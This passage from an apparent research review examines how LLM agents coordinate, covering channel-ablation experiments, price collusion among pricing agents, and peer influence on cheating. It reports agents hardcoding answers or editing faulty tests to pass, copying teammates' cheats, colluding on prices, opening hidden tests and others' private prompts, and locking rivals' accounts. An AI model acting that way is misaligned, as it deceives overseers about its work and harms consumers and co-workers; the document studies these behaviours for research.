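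The improvement doesn't rule out a common cause. The runs used differently worded prompts, so identical wording can't explain the match, but the models may still have learned similar ideas about sensible teamwork. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard layouts and the agents also did well on two new ones. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of earlier training.

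Two of their other experiments changed a possible cause directly. In one, they told the agents to maximise the score with a copy instead of with unseen partners. The more capable models then wrote programs that scored higher when paired with copies of themselves, and the gap between this score and their score with programs from other runs was larger. The agents were therefore adjusting their programs to the partner they expected, which is stronger evidence of coordination than a high score alone.

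The other experiment added a common cause, a written guide to conventions that human players use in the card game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own, and give each other limited hints. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the guide, then paired their programs with a bot that follows the same conventions but had never played with them. The guide raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs from 7.4 to 18.5, and that of GPT-6 Astra's from 12.1 to 20.0. For comparison, two copies of the bot score about 21 when they play together.

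Once play begins, partners can also influence each other, which can add to the coordination that their common cause provides. Some Overcooked layouts require partners to form a convention as they cook, and the better programs signal their planned actions and change them if the partner does something else. Some models still found this difficult. On one such layout, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 when paired with themselves, but 120 with programs from separate runs. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) offers preliminary evidence of a smaller penalty for mixing models in Hanabi, where teams combining a stronger and a weaker model scored between the two models' results with their own copies.

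### Forcing a price cut

Economists developed a test for a kind of coordination that depends on influence. Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose each earns 10 a day at the high price, and one could earn 15 for a day by undercutting the other. If the rival then cuts its own price, the first seller earns 6 the next day and 8 the day after, before its profit returns to 10. Undercutting would gain the seller 5 and then lose it 6, so both sellers keep their prices high.

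When the threat of punishment works, nobody cuts prices, so there is no punishment to observe. Prices can also stay high because the sellers haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by forcing one agent to cut its price for one period and then letting both agents choose freely again. Emilio Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 with pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The rival cut its price in response, and both programs gradually returned to high prices over the following periods.

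Both the rival's price cut and the later recovery matter. If the rival does not react, no threat is holding prices up. If it cuts its price and both prices stay low, the forced cut has started ordinary competition. If the two agents merely copy each other's last price, the low price passes back and forth between them indefinitely. Even a cut followed by a recovery may not be punishment, because the rival may have lowered its price simply to win back customers. Punishment is a better explanation if the rival goes lower than its immediate profit would justify. An experimenter can calculate that limit because the demand for each product is known.

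Pricing agents based on language models don't need the long training that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two such agents set prices over many periods. Each saw both agents' past prices and its own sales, and was instructed to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer program. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level. An August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

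Small changes in the prompt's wording had large effects. When the prompt repeated that long-term profit was the goal, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. If two firms independently buy agents with similar prompts, the shared wording is a common cause that could raise both firms' prices.

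Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent responded to its competitor's earlier prices. When one agent set a low price, the other tended to set low prices afterward, and the effect faded over several periods. This is consistent with punishment, but it is weaker evidence than forcing one agent to cut its price would give. The agents chose the prices themselves, so anything that affected both could have made their prices fall together.

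The experimenters reset a run to an earlier point, replaced an agent's recent reasoning with text about avoiding a price war taken from other runs, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that worries about a price war can cause an agent to keep its own price high, but not that the competitor would have started one. To test that, the experimenters would have to set one agent's price and observe the other's.

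*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar analyses of reward and punishment to possible remedies and considers how penalties should work. It points out that a fixed fine stays the same however large or long-lasting the overcharge is, whereas damages grow with the harm.

### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competition law distinguishes joint from independent action differently than these experiments do. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a claimant has to show some form of agreement. Rivals do not break it merely by independently watching each other and charging similar prices, even if each knows the other will follow. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty similarly covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, but leaves each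 firm free to adapt to what it sees its competitors do.

The legal category of parallel conduct therefore includes several of the relations that we distinguish in this report. Two firms' prices might rise together because their costs rose, because their agents have the same weights, or because each agent punishes the other's price cuts. Economists call the last of these tacit collusion, and it meets our definition of coordinated action. Forcing one agent to cut its price can identify tacit collusion, but it would not prove an agreement, because the agents may have learned to punish each other just by watching prices.

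The test can also miss illegal agreements. If managers at two firms agree to fix prices and then give their agents the same fixed price list, a forced cut by one agent will produce no reaction from the other. The agreement is illegal even though the agents don't influence each other. The evidence for it would be in the managers' messages and in how both firms came to have the same list. Likewise, two firms' agents may behave in exactly the same way whether the firms happened to buy the same pricing agent, which is a common cause, or agreed to use it to keep prices up, which is an agreement.

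Companies still have to explain what their agents do. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a firm cannot claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

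## Experiments that open or close the channel between agents

When agents succeed together, an experimenter can find out how much of that success depends on contact by removing the channel between them. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach another, such as a messaging tool or a shared file. If the agents, tasks and prompts stay the same, the effect of the channel is

$$P(\text{success}\mid do(\text{channel open})) - P(\text{success}\mid do(\text{channel closed}))$$

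The agents share weights and wording whether the channel is open or closed, so these alone cannot explain the difference in success between the two conditions. They may explain any success that remains when the channel is closed.

Removing only the channel is hard. Taking away a messaging tool also shortens the prompt and leaves the agent with fewer possible actions, and either change could affect the result. The agents may also have another way to communicate that the experimenter has overlooked.

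### A store that agents did not know they shared

The Tampere experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues avoids most of these problems. Its four agents were copies of one model and shared a store, and two of them each held half of the same calculation. The prompt presented the store as each agent's own and did not mention other agents. Listing the store showed the names of the entries but not who had written them.

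In the run described earlier, which ended with the answer 1326, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the other those of 659838. Their tasks called the two sums C_B and C_A and asked for the product. The pair took six steps each:

| Step | Agent that could compute C_B | Agent that could compute C_A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the store and finds it empty | Lists the store and finds it empty |
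| 2 | Saves C_B = 34 | Saves C_A = 39 |
| 3 | Lists the store and sees C_A | Lists the store and sees C_B |
| 4 | Reads C_A and gets 39 | Reads C_B and gets 34 |
| 5 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 6 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

The whole run took less than three minutes.

To close the channel, the researchers gave each agent a private store and left the prompt, the operations and the format of the results unchanged. With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the channel open and in 0 of 50 with it closed. Another researcher in the group separately built a second version of the experiment, in which the results were 47 of 50 and 0 of 50.

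The zeros are unsurprising, because an agent without its partner's number could only guess. They mainly confirm that the agents had no other route to the answer. The 49 and 47 are more informative, since they show that agents almost always used a channel that nobody had told them about. An earlier control removed the store, and joint success with gpt-5-nano fell from 15 of 49 runs to 0 of 49. That control also removed a paragraph of the prompt and three of the four operations, so the drop is harder to attribute to the missing store alone.

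The prompt also included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers deleted those words but kept the store shared, the number of runs in which any gpt-6-astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both the original experiment and the replication. Joint success fell from 49 runs to 1 in the original and from 47 to 0 in the replication.

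The step logs show why. Both agents always listed the store at the start, before their partner had written anything. In the original experiment, which advised agents to check again, 99 of 100 looked again after their partner's first entry. Without that advice, none did, and the agents also wrote less. At least one of the pair saved a result in only 28 of 50 runs. The channel was open the whole time, but it has an effect only if one agent writes to it and the other looks afterwards.

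Differences between models came mostly from whether agents saved their half of the calculation to the store. Google's gemini-3.7-flash never did so in 100 runs, and no pair succeeded. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, its agents found the half they needed and succeeded in 50 of 50 runs. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0 of 50 to 48 of 50. The earlier failures therefore don't show that these models ignore other agents' entries, because there was almost never anything for them to read.

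### How the replication fared

The second researcher worked from a written protocol without access to the original system. Before comparing results, the two sides exchanged digital fingerprints of their files so that neither could change them unnoticed. The original team collected most of its main data after seeing some early replication figures, although it had already fixed its prompts. This does not affect the private-store and checking experiments, because both sides locked those designs before collecting any data.

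With the original prompts, most models behaved similarly in the original experiment and the replication. In every valid run with gpt-6-astra or Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one agent read another's entry. With gpt-5.4-mini, this happened in 26 of 49 runs in the original but only 7 of 28 in the replication. With gpt-5.4, it happened in all 50 original runs. No rate could be estimated for gpt-5.4 in the replication because 49 of 50 runs were invalid. The model put several commands into one reply, and the software accepted only one at a time.

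The researcher also reworded the tasks and prompts. Joint success with gpt-6-astra was then only 13 of 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no valid runs, because it often wrote an explanation before its command and a stricter program rejected those replies.

Losing runs in this way can bias the results. In one set of 173 rejected replies from gpt-5.4-mini, half began with a command to save something. Excluding those runs made the model's agents look less likely to leave results for others to find. Abrahamsson and colleagues sent 50 of the model's requests through two services and got multiple commands from only one, so part of the apparent difference in behaviour came from the connection to the model.

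### Accidental reads

With the new wording, gpt-5-nano's agents read one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs, although they never listed the store's contents and no pair succeeded. Most of these reads were accidental. An agent saved a number under a name such as "calc" or "temp", another agent saved its own number under the same name, and the first agent then read back the wrong value. When Abrahamsson and colleagues excluded entries whose names the reader had also used, 2 of the 17 runs remained. The same correction changed none of the original experiment's counts.

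A log of reads therefore measures access, not influence. An agent may read an entry and ignore it, as one of the other two agents did in the run above. The experiment with both halves already in the store tests influence, because adding the entries changed what the agents submitted. A more precise test would save a wrong number in the store. If the saved C_A were 40 instead of 39, an agent that relied on it would submit 1360.

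Showing intent requires separate evidence. The entries do not provide it, because the Tampere agents could not tell whether anyone else could read the entries.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues tested whether positive signalling, where messages carry information about their sender, could emerge without positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They scrambled the channel during training, so that each agent sent its messages as usual but its partner received random ones.

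The messages still carried information about the sender's next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones. No agent ever received the messages that were scrambled, so the senders could not have learned to make them informative because doing so helped. The messages were probably informative because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two choices separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

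They also warn against testing a channel by removing it after training. A network that has always received messages may fail when it gets blank ones, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Similarly, a language model agent told to wait for a colleague's report may waste steps when none arrives, and the experimenter would then overestimate how useful the report's contents were. The experimenter could also underestimate their usefulness, because agents that lose a channel may do just as well by following a shared convention.

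An open channel can also fail at several points. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the message format must preserve the information the group needs, the sender must pick out the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. A group's final score cannot show which requirement was not met.

In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the vote. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The groups that chose wrongly therefore had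 enough information and a way to share it, but their agents either did not mention what they knew or did not persuade the others.

### Differences between identical set-ups

Communication between agents also affects performance on longer tasks, though the effect depends on what researchers measure. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) had two agents work on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The pair worked 1.54 times as fast as a single agent with GPT-6 Astra and 2.02 times as fast with Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers removed only the information about what the other agent was doing, the pair became slower than one agent, at 0.87 and 0.82 times its speed, respectively. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication sharply reduced scores on tasks that teammates had to perform together.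 Scores on ordinary tasks changed much less, falling from 13.8% to 11.6% with a Gemini model and rising from 7.3% to 8.3% with a Gemma model.

Small changes like these may be noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much results vary when the channel does nothing. They built a store of failed actions that could warn agents not to repeat a mistake, and tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks. The store was empty on the first attempt at each task, so all versions of the system should have performed equally well. Yet two of them differed by a statistically significant 18 percentage points (p = 0.012). When the researchers repeated the comparison with a new random seed, the difference was −3 points.

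Part of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose replies differed between runs and changed the course of the conversations. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy note that for seven of ten recent multi-agent designs, the reported gains were smaller than the variation they found. Those gains may still be real, because the noise depends on the model and the task. But a study that compares runs with a channel to runs without one should also compare two sets of runs under the same conditions. The fall from 49 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the Tampere experiment is much too large to be noise of this kind.

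Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend separately examining the cases in which the channel was not empty. In those cases, they detected no benefit from the warnings, but the two versions differed on only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison.

### What messages measure in coding teams

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) represents each of 1,902 runs of coding teams on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a network of agents and files. A message links one agent to another, saving a file links the agent to the file, and reading a file links it to the reader. Each link has a time and a size, so the researchers could see when agents made contact and whether they worked through messages or files.

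The teams had two kinds of task. In one, each agent held part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to combine the parts. In the other, agents were responsible for consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree on what passed from one step to the next. The researchers counted two agents as having a lasting link if at least one had sent the other two or more messages. The kind of task had a large effect on who talked to whom. In teams of eight, the average agent had lasting links with 5.5 of its seven teammates on the specification task and 3.0 on the calculation.

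To measure how messages grew with team size, Destefanis and Aste estimated an exponent k:

$$\text{messages} \propto n^{k}$$

where n is the number of agents. If k is 2, doubling the team quadruples the number of messages. They collected the data twice with identical prompts. For the chain, k was 1.92 and 1.93. For the shared specification it was 1.76 in one collection and 2.44 in the other, so going from two agents to eight would multiply messages by about 11 or by about 29. In the most extreme case, the same set-up averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other. A single run, or even ten runs from one collection, can therefore be a poor guide to how a team communicates.

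Even a stable message count would not measure coordination. In some eight-agent teams, the specification had only four parts, so four agents received none of it. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. In another experiment, requiring teams to coordinate through files cut the average number of messages from 134 to 26 per run without measurably lowering the success rate. Teams succeeded in 48 of 60 runs under this rule and in 49 of 62 when they could choose.

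The clearest case is a rounding failure in an eight-step invoice calculation, in which one step computed the tax and the next formatted the invoice. The specification required the tax step to pass on unrounded figures and the formatting step to round once at the end. Rounding earlier can change the result. For example, two taxes of 1.004 add up to 2.01 if rounded at the end but 2.00 if each is rounded first.

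Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs, because the same agent owned both steps and had both halves of the rule. In teams of eight, each half belonged to a different agent, and all ten runs failed at this point. The agents in those runs always discussed rounding, and they sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but they never settled the question. Someone who only counted messages, even just those about rounding, would have thought the agents were dealing with it.

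The number of agents and the division of the rule changed together, so the experiment does not show that larger teams are bad at such tasks. Giving one agent in an eight-agent team both steps would separate the effect of team size from the effect of dividing the rule.

Destefanis and Aste also found channels they had not meant to leave open. Agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs, the reference solution in 77, another agent's private prompt in 129 and the shared message log in 52. Two agents that read the same reference solution could write code that fits together without exchanging messages. The researchers therefore repeated the most important comparisons in 244 runs, with the sensitive files moved and decoys in their place. Agents opened the decoy for the hidden tests in 80% of these runs, and the results on file use held up. The figures on the 26 and 134 messages come from these sealed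 runs. Even in these runs, the log of file access covers only files opened with the standard tools, so it could miss a file opened with a typed command.

### Shared blind spots and errors added by talking

Closing the channel also lets researchers separate mistakes that agents have in common because they share weaknesses from mistakes they talked each other into. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined four small open-weight models with five prompt styles to make 20 agents. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, first independently and then in four communication layouts.

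In the chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers before giving its own. In the debate, every agent saw everybody's first answer and could then revise its own. In the tree, agents at the bottom answered alone and each agent above them saw two answers from the level below. In the hub, one agent saw all the answers and the others saw none. A regression estimated how much each layout, and each kind of similarity between agents, added to the correlation of their errors:

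| | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| No communication, different models and prompt styles | 0.35 |
| Added by the chain | +0.18 |
| Added by the debate | +0.12 |
| Added by the tree | +0.07 |
| Added by the hub | +0.01 |
| Added by using the same model | +0.10 |
| Added by using the same prompt style | +0.01 |

Agents that saw more of one another's answers generally had more strongly correlated errors. The hub provides a check on this pattern, because almost none of its pairs exchanged anything and its correlation hardly changed. By the earlier formula for the effective number of agents, agents with a correlation of 0.35 would count as at most 2.8 independent ones, however many there were. At the chain's correlation of 0.53, the limit is 1.9.

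The figure for shared models is less certain. The paper reports that using the same model adds 0.10 to the correlation but explains 0.00% of its variation. About a fifth of the possible pairs in the pool use the same model, so an effect of that size should explain roughly 5%. At least one of the two numbers is probably wrong, so it is hard to say whether sharing a model matters more or less than talking. The baseline of 0.35 also reflects differences in question difficulty as well as shared weaknesses, because Huang and colleagues estimated correlations within groups of 20 similar questions, and some questions in a group will be harder than others for every model.

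Agents also become more alike when they correct one another, so a higher correlation is not always harmful. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the answer each agent gave alone with its answer to the same question after communication. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 32% of answers that had been right became wrong in the chain.

Much of this was probably not caused by communication. In the hub layout, 23% of right answers on the same test became wrong, although all but one of the agents answered without seeing another agent's answer. Those agents were only answering a second time, and language models often give different answers when asked again. If 23% is the normal rate of change, communication accounts for about 9 of the chain's 32 percentage points. The same comparison suggests that communication helped considerably on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems,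 where 55% of wrong answers became right in the chain and 25% in the hub.

### Agents in shared codebases

Anthropic's experiments used larger groups and looser tasks, so they are closer to real deployments but harder to interpret. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, or about 10 per million tokens of output. Agents that worked separately found 21, or about 3 per million.

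This difference partly reflects where the agents were allowed to search. The separate agents had to search assigned parts of the code, while the group could look anywhere, and about half of its discoveries were outside those parts. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the assigned parts, the two methods found similar numbers per token. A fair test of the forum would give both sets of agents the same freedom and the same budget. The group may still have benefited from talking, since its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

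In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They had a forum and a shared code repository, where they submitted changes as pull requests to be merged into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that were merged and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

The merge rate and the degree of file sharing have to be read together. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned most of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a fairly high degree of file sharing. Keeping to separate files can be a form of coordination if the agents divided the work to avoid conflicts, but their merge rate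 would also be high if they had merely ignored one another. None of the groups produced a good game.

An early version of the experiment shows how a common cause can interfere with coordination. Thirty agents on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a separate line of work named "mvp-game-loop". The name is too specific for so many agents to have chosen it by chance. Their identical weights and similar instructions can explain the match without a plan, and a team that was managing its shared repository would have avoided the clash.

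Agents can also influence one another strongly while working at cross purposes. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. They soon noticed that somebody was undoing their work, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another's accounts. They coordinated only later, if at all, when they worked out that their instructions conflicted and negotiated a truce. Agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle.

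Finally, Anthropic closed a private channel between competing sellers. Three to eight agents with identical costs set prices, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With the channel open, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed every seller's price.

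Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the evidence is stronger for the first. The board was still a channel, so the experiment compared two ways of communicating and had no condition without communication. Prices might also match because of competition, or because sellers with the same model and costs independently chose the same price. Hiding the board would show whether the match depended on the agents seeing each other's prices. If it did, the forced price cut described earlier would help distinguish collusion from competition.

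## Experiments that control what an agent hears from others

Opening a channel between agents shows how much they gain from contact, but not which messages made the difference. To find that out, an experimenter can write the messages and assign them to agents at random. As with any random assignment, this rules out a common cause of the message and the agent's behaviour. The effect of a message m on cheating, for example, is

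$$P(\text{cheats}\mid do(\text{message}=m)) - P(\text{cheats}\mid do(\text{baseline}))$$

The size and meaning of the effect depend on the baseline.

### What to compare a message with

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The agent works alone | The whole team setting, including any extra instructions |
| A teammate is present but silent | What the teammate said |
| The agent answers again without a peer | The peer's answer, apart from the agent's own changes of mind |
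| The agent sees the same content without a speaker | The fact that the content came from a peer |

Agents working alone are often a poor baseline for measuring the effect of what agents hear from others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to trick the test could pass it, and the instructions forbade such tricks. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of those working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

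The cause was the statement in the team instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this statement to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Someone who only compared teams with lone agents would have attributed the statement's effect to the team.

Two other experiments separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of who sent it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compares agents that answer again with no peer, agents that see some content without a source, and agents that see the same content presented as peers' answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) inserts the statement "The answer is B" into a prompt, either on its own or attributed to named people or experts. The model always gives its most likely answer, so any change after the insertion comes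 from the inserted text.

Vaid found that an anonymous snippet of working cheat code raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and that attributing the snippet to a teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect would therefore have occurred without a teammate.

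### A teammate who admits to cheating

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) studied 420 teams, 60 for each of seven models. Each team had three agents on the same model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers had scripted. They used a silent teammate as the baseline. They preregistered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

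Every agent had to write a short function that met a specification and passed five tests, but the fifth test contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to identify leap years under the Gregorian calendar, and the fifth test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five only by editing the fifth test or by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input. Software detected both kinds of cheating.

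The prompt put the agents under pressure by stating that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, that the agent's three previous attempts had failed, and that the team lead had criticised them. It also included instructions to work alone and not to discuss tasks. Teammates had different tasks, so they could not copy one another's solutions.

Once all three agents had run their tests, the scripted teammate posted a message or stayed silent. In a third of the teams, it admitted that it had written the expected value into its code and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In another third, it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained the problem in its report. Agents saw a notice that a message was waiting, but had to open the chat to read it.

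| Model | Silent teammate | Teammate reports honestly | Teammate admits cheating | Passed the faulty test on the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
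| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.1% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% | |

The first three columns of figures give the share of agents that cheated. The last column gives the share that had passed the faulty test before the teammate could post.

### Three percentage points and an odds ratio of 1.96

The admission raised cheating by 3.3 percentage points, or 14 agents out of 420. Ozer and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.46), which is consistent with this small increase because it describes a different group of agents.

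The odds of cheating are the number of agents that cheated divided by the number that did not. The regression only compares agents that have the same model and task. The Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, so they provide no information about the odds ratio, and Gemini provides very little. On the other three models, 144 of 180 agents cheated when their teammate was silent, and 159 of 180 after the admission. The odds rose from 144/36 = 4 to 159/21 = 7.6, a ratio of 1.9.

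Odds ratios also make changes near 100% look large. On these three models, cheating rose from 80% to 88%, but the number of agents that did not cheat fell by more than 40%, from 36 to 21. Pooling all seven models gives an odds ratio of only 1.16, because agents that would have behaved the same way in both conditions make the conditions look alike.

DeepSeek accounts for most of the result. After the admission, 12 more DeepSeek agents and 7 more Qwen agents cheated, while 4 fewer Kimi agents and 1 fewer Gemini agent did. The honest report had a larger effect, with 30 fewer agents cheating (odds ratio 0.35), and DeepSeek accounted for 20 of the 30. The experiment is strong evidence that a teammate's message can change what some agents do, but the effect varied too much between models to support a single figure for how strongly AI agents influence one another.

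### Shared cheating without a message

Most of the cheating did not depend on the message. With a silent teammate, 264 agents cheated, and 278 did after the admission, so about 95% of the cheating after the admission would have been expected without it. Every GPT-5.6 Sol agent cheated, and none of them opened the chat. An investigator who found such a team, with an admission in its chat and three cheating agents, could easily conclude that the teammate had led them to cheat.

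The choice of model alone makes teammates' behaviour strongly dependent. In teams with a silent teammate, a randomly chosen agent cheated 63% of the time. Even if agents on the same model acted independently, the probability that an agent cheated would rise to about 89% given that its teammate had cheated, because a team with one cheater is probably not running on Claude.

Ozer and colleagues suggest that the message changed behaviour only where agents had not yet decided. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi, whose agents had mostly written the cheat before the teammate spoke, but it does not explain Gemini. Nearly all of Gemini's agents read the message, and only 3.3% had passed the faulty test before the teammate spoke, yet almost all went on to cheat whatever the teammate said. An agent may therefore be open to influence only if it has not yet acted and could plausibly either cheat or not.

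The three tested agents could also read one another's posts, so the effect of the scripted message includes anything they passed on. Ozer and colleagues allowed for this by calculating confidence intervals with the team as the unit. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted. In DeepSeek teams where a tested agent had posted, 30 of the 46 agents that read such a post cheated, compared with 15 of the 25 that did not read one. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because agents chose whether to read the posts.

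The agents' explanations provide more direct evidence of influence. Among cheating agents, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. For DeepSeek, the figures were 35.6% and 2.1%, or about 21 agents and 1. The admission also led more agents to cheat, which could have biased this comparison, but it added only 12 DeepSeek cheaters, too few to account for the difference. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites" and attributed this to the scripted teammate.

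Half the teams had also been told that a human auditor would read the chat. Agents in those teams broke the rule against discussing their tasks about twice as often (6.3% compared with 3.2%). Many of their posts reported the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead directly, so the agents may have treated the monitored chat as a place to report problems.

### Why another experiment found much larger effects

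Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after an accepted cheat appeared in their team's record, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. But other agents had written those records while working on the same problems. A problem that led one agent to cheat was likely to lead the next to cheat too, so part of this difference may be due to the problems rather than the records.

Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty. Having one accepted cheat in the record, rather than none, raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. These effects are still far larger than those Ozer and colleagues found.

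Vaid's agents saw working code for the problem they had to solve, with a label showing that the system had accepted it, whereas Ozer and colleagues' agents read a short message about somebody else's task. Cheating rates also had more room to rise in Vaid's experiment, since many of the agents did not cheat without the planted record. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in either experiment, and in Vaid's it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

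Vaid changed only the label to test how much the system's approval mattered. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore had a large effect, but most agents still copied code they knew had been penalised. When an AI reviewer set the labels and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

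### Who changes whose mind

Ozer and colleagues gave every model the same scripted messages, so their experiment cannot show whether some models are more persuasive than others. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) let the models write the messages. They tested seven open-weight models on three tasks: detecting sarcasm, judging whether a text's sentiment was positive, and answering yes-or-no common-sense questions.

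In the first round, each model labelled every text ten times and gave a short explanation each time. In the second, the researchers showed one model, the listener, one of its own answers and an opposing answer from another model, the speaker. The listener then had to decide again. For a label y that the speaker supports, the shift is

$$\Delta^{y} = p^{y}_{\text{after}} - p^{y}_{\text{before}}$$

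Suppose the listener labels a text sarcastic in 2 of its 10 first answers. After seeing one of its "literal" answers next to a speaker's "sarcastic" one, it answers "sarcastic" in 7 of 10 repetitions. The shift is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Laustsen and colleagues average positive shifts into an influence score, scaled so that complete conversion to the speaker's answer scores 1. They average negative shifts separately into a backfire score, which can fall to −1.

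On the sarcasm task, the influence scores for the largest model of each family were:

| Listener | Gemma 27B speaks | GPT-OSS 20B speaks | Llama 70B speaks | Qwen 72B speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Influence was often one-sided. GPT-OSS almost always influenced Llama more than Llama influenced GPT-OSS, with average scores of 0.58 and 0.11. Scores also depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Listeners' scores, averaged over speakers, ranged from 0.28 to 0.89, while speakers' scores, averaged over listeners, ranged from 0.39 to 0.67. Across all three tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for listeners and 0.10 for speakers.

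A model's consistency when working alone did not predict how well it resisted influence from other agents. Gemma 27B gave the same label all ten times for 98% of the sarcasm texts when working alone, yet it changed its answers more than any other listener.

Laustsen and colleagues also swapped the answers of Llama and GPT-OSS, so that each model saw the other's answer as its own and its own answer as the speaker's. Both models still tended to favour what GPT-OSS had written, so the content of a message seems to have mattered more than its source. GPT-OSS wrote longer explanations, averaging 23 words to Llama's 7.

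### Persuasion or a second thought

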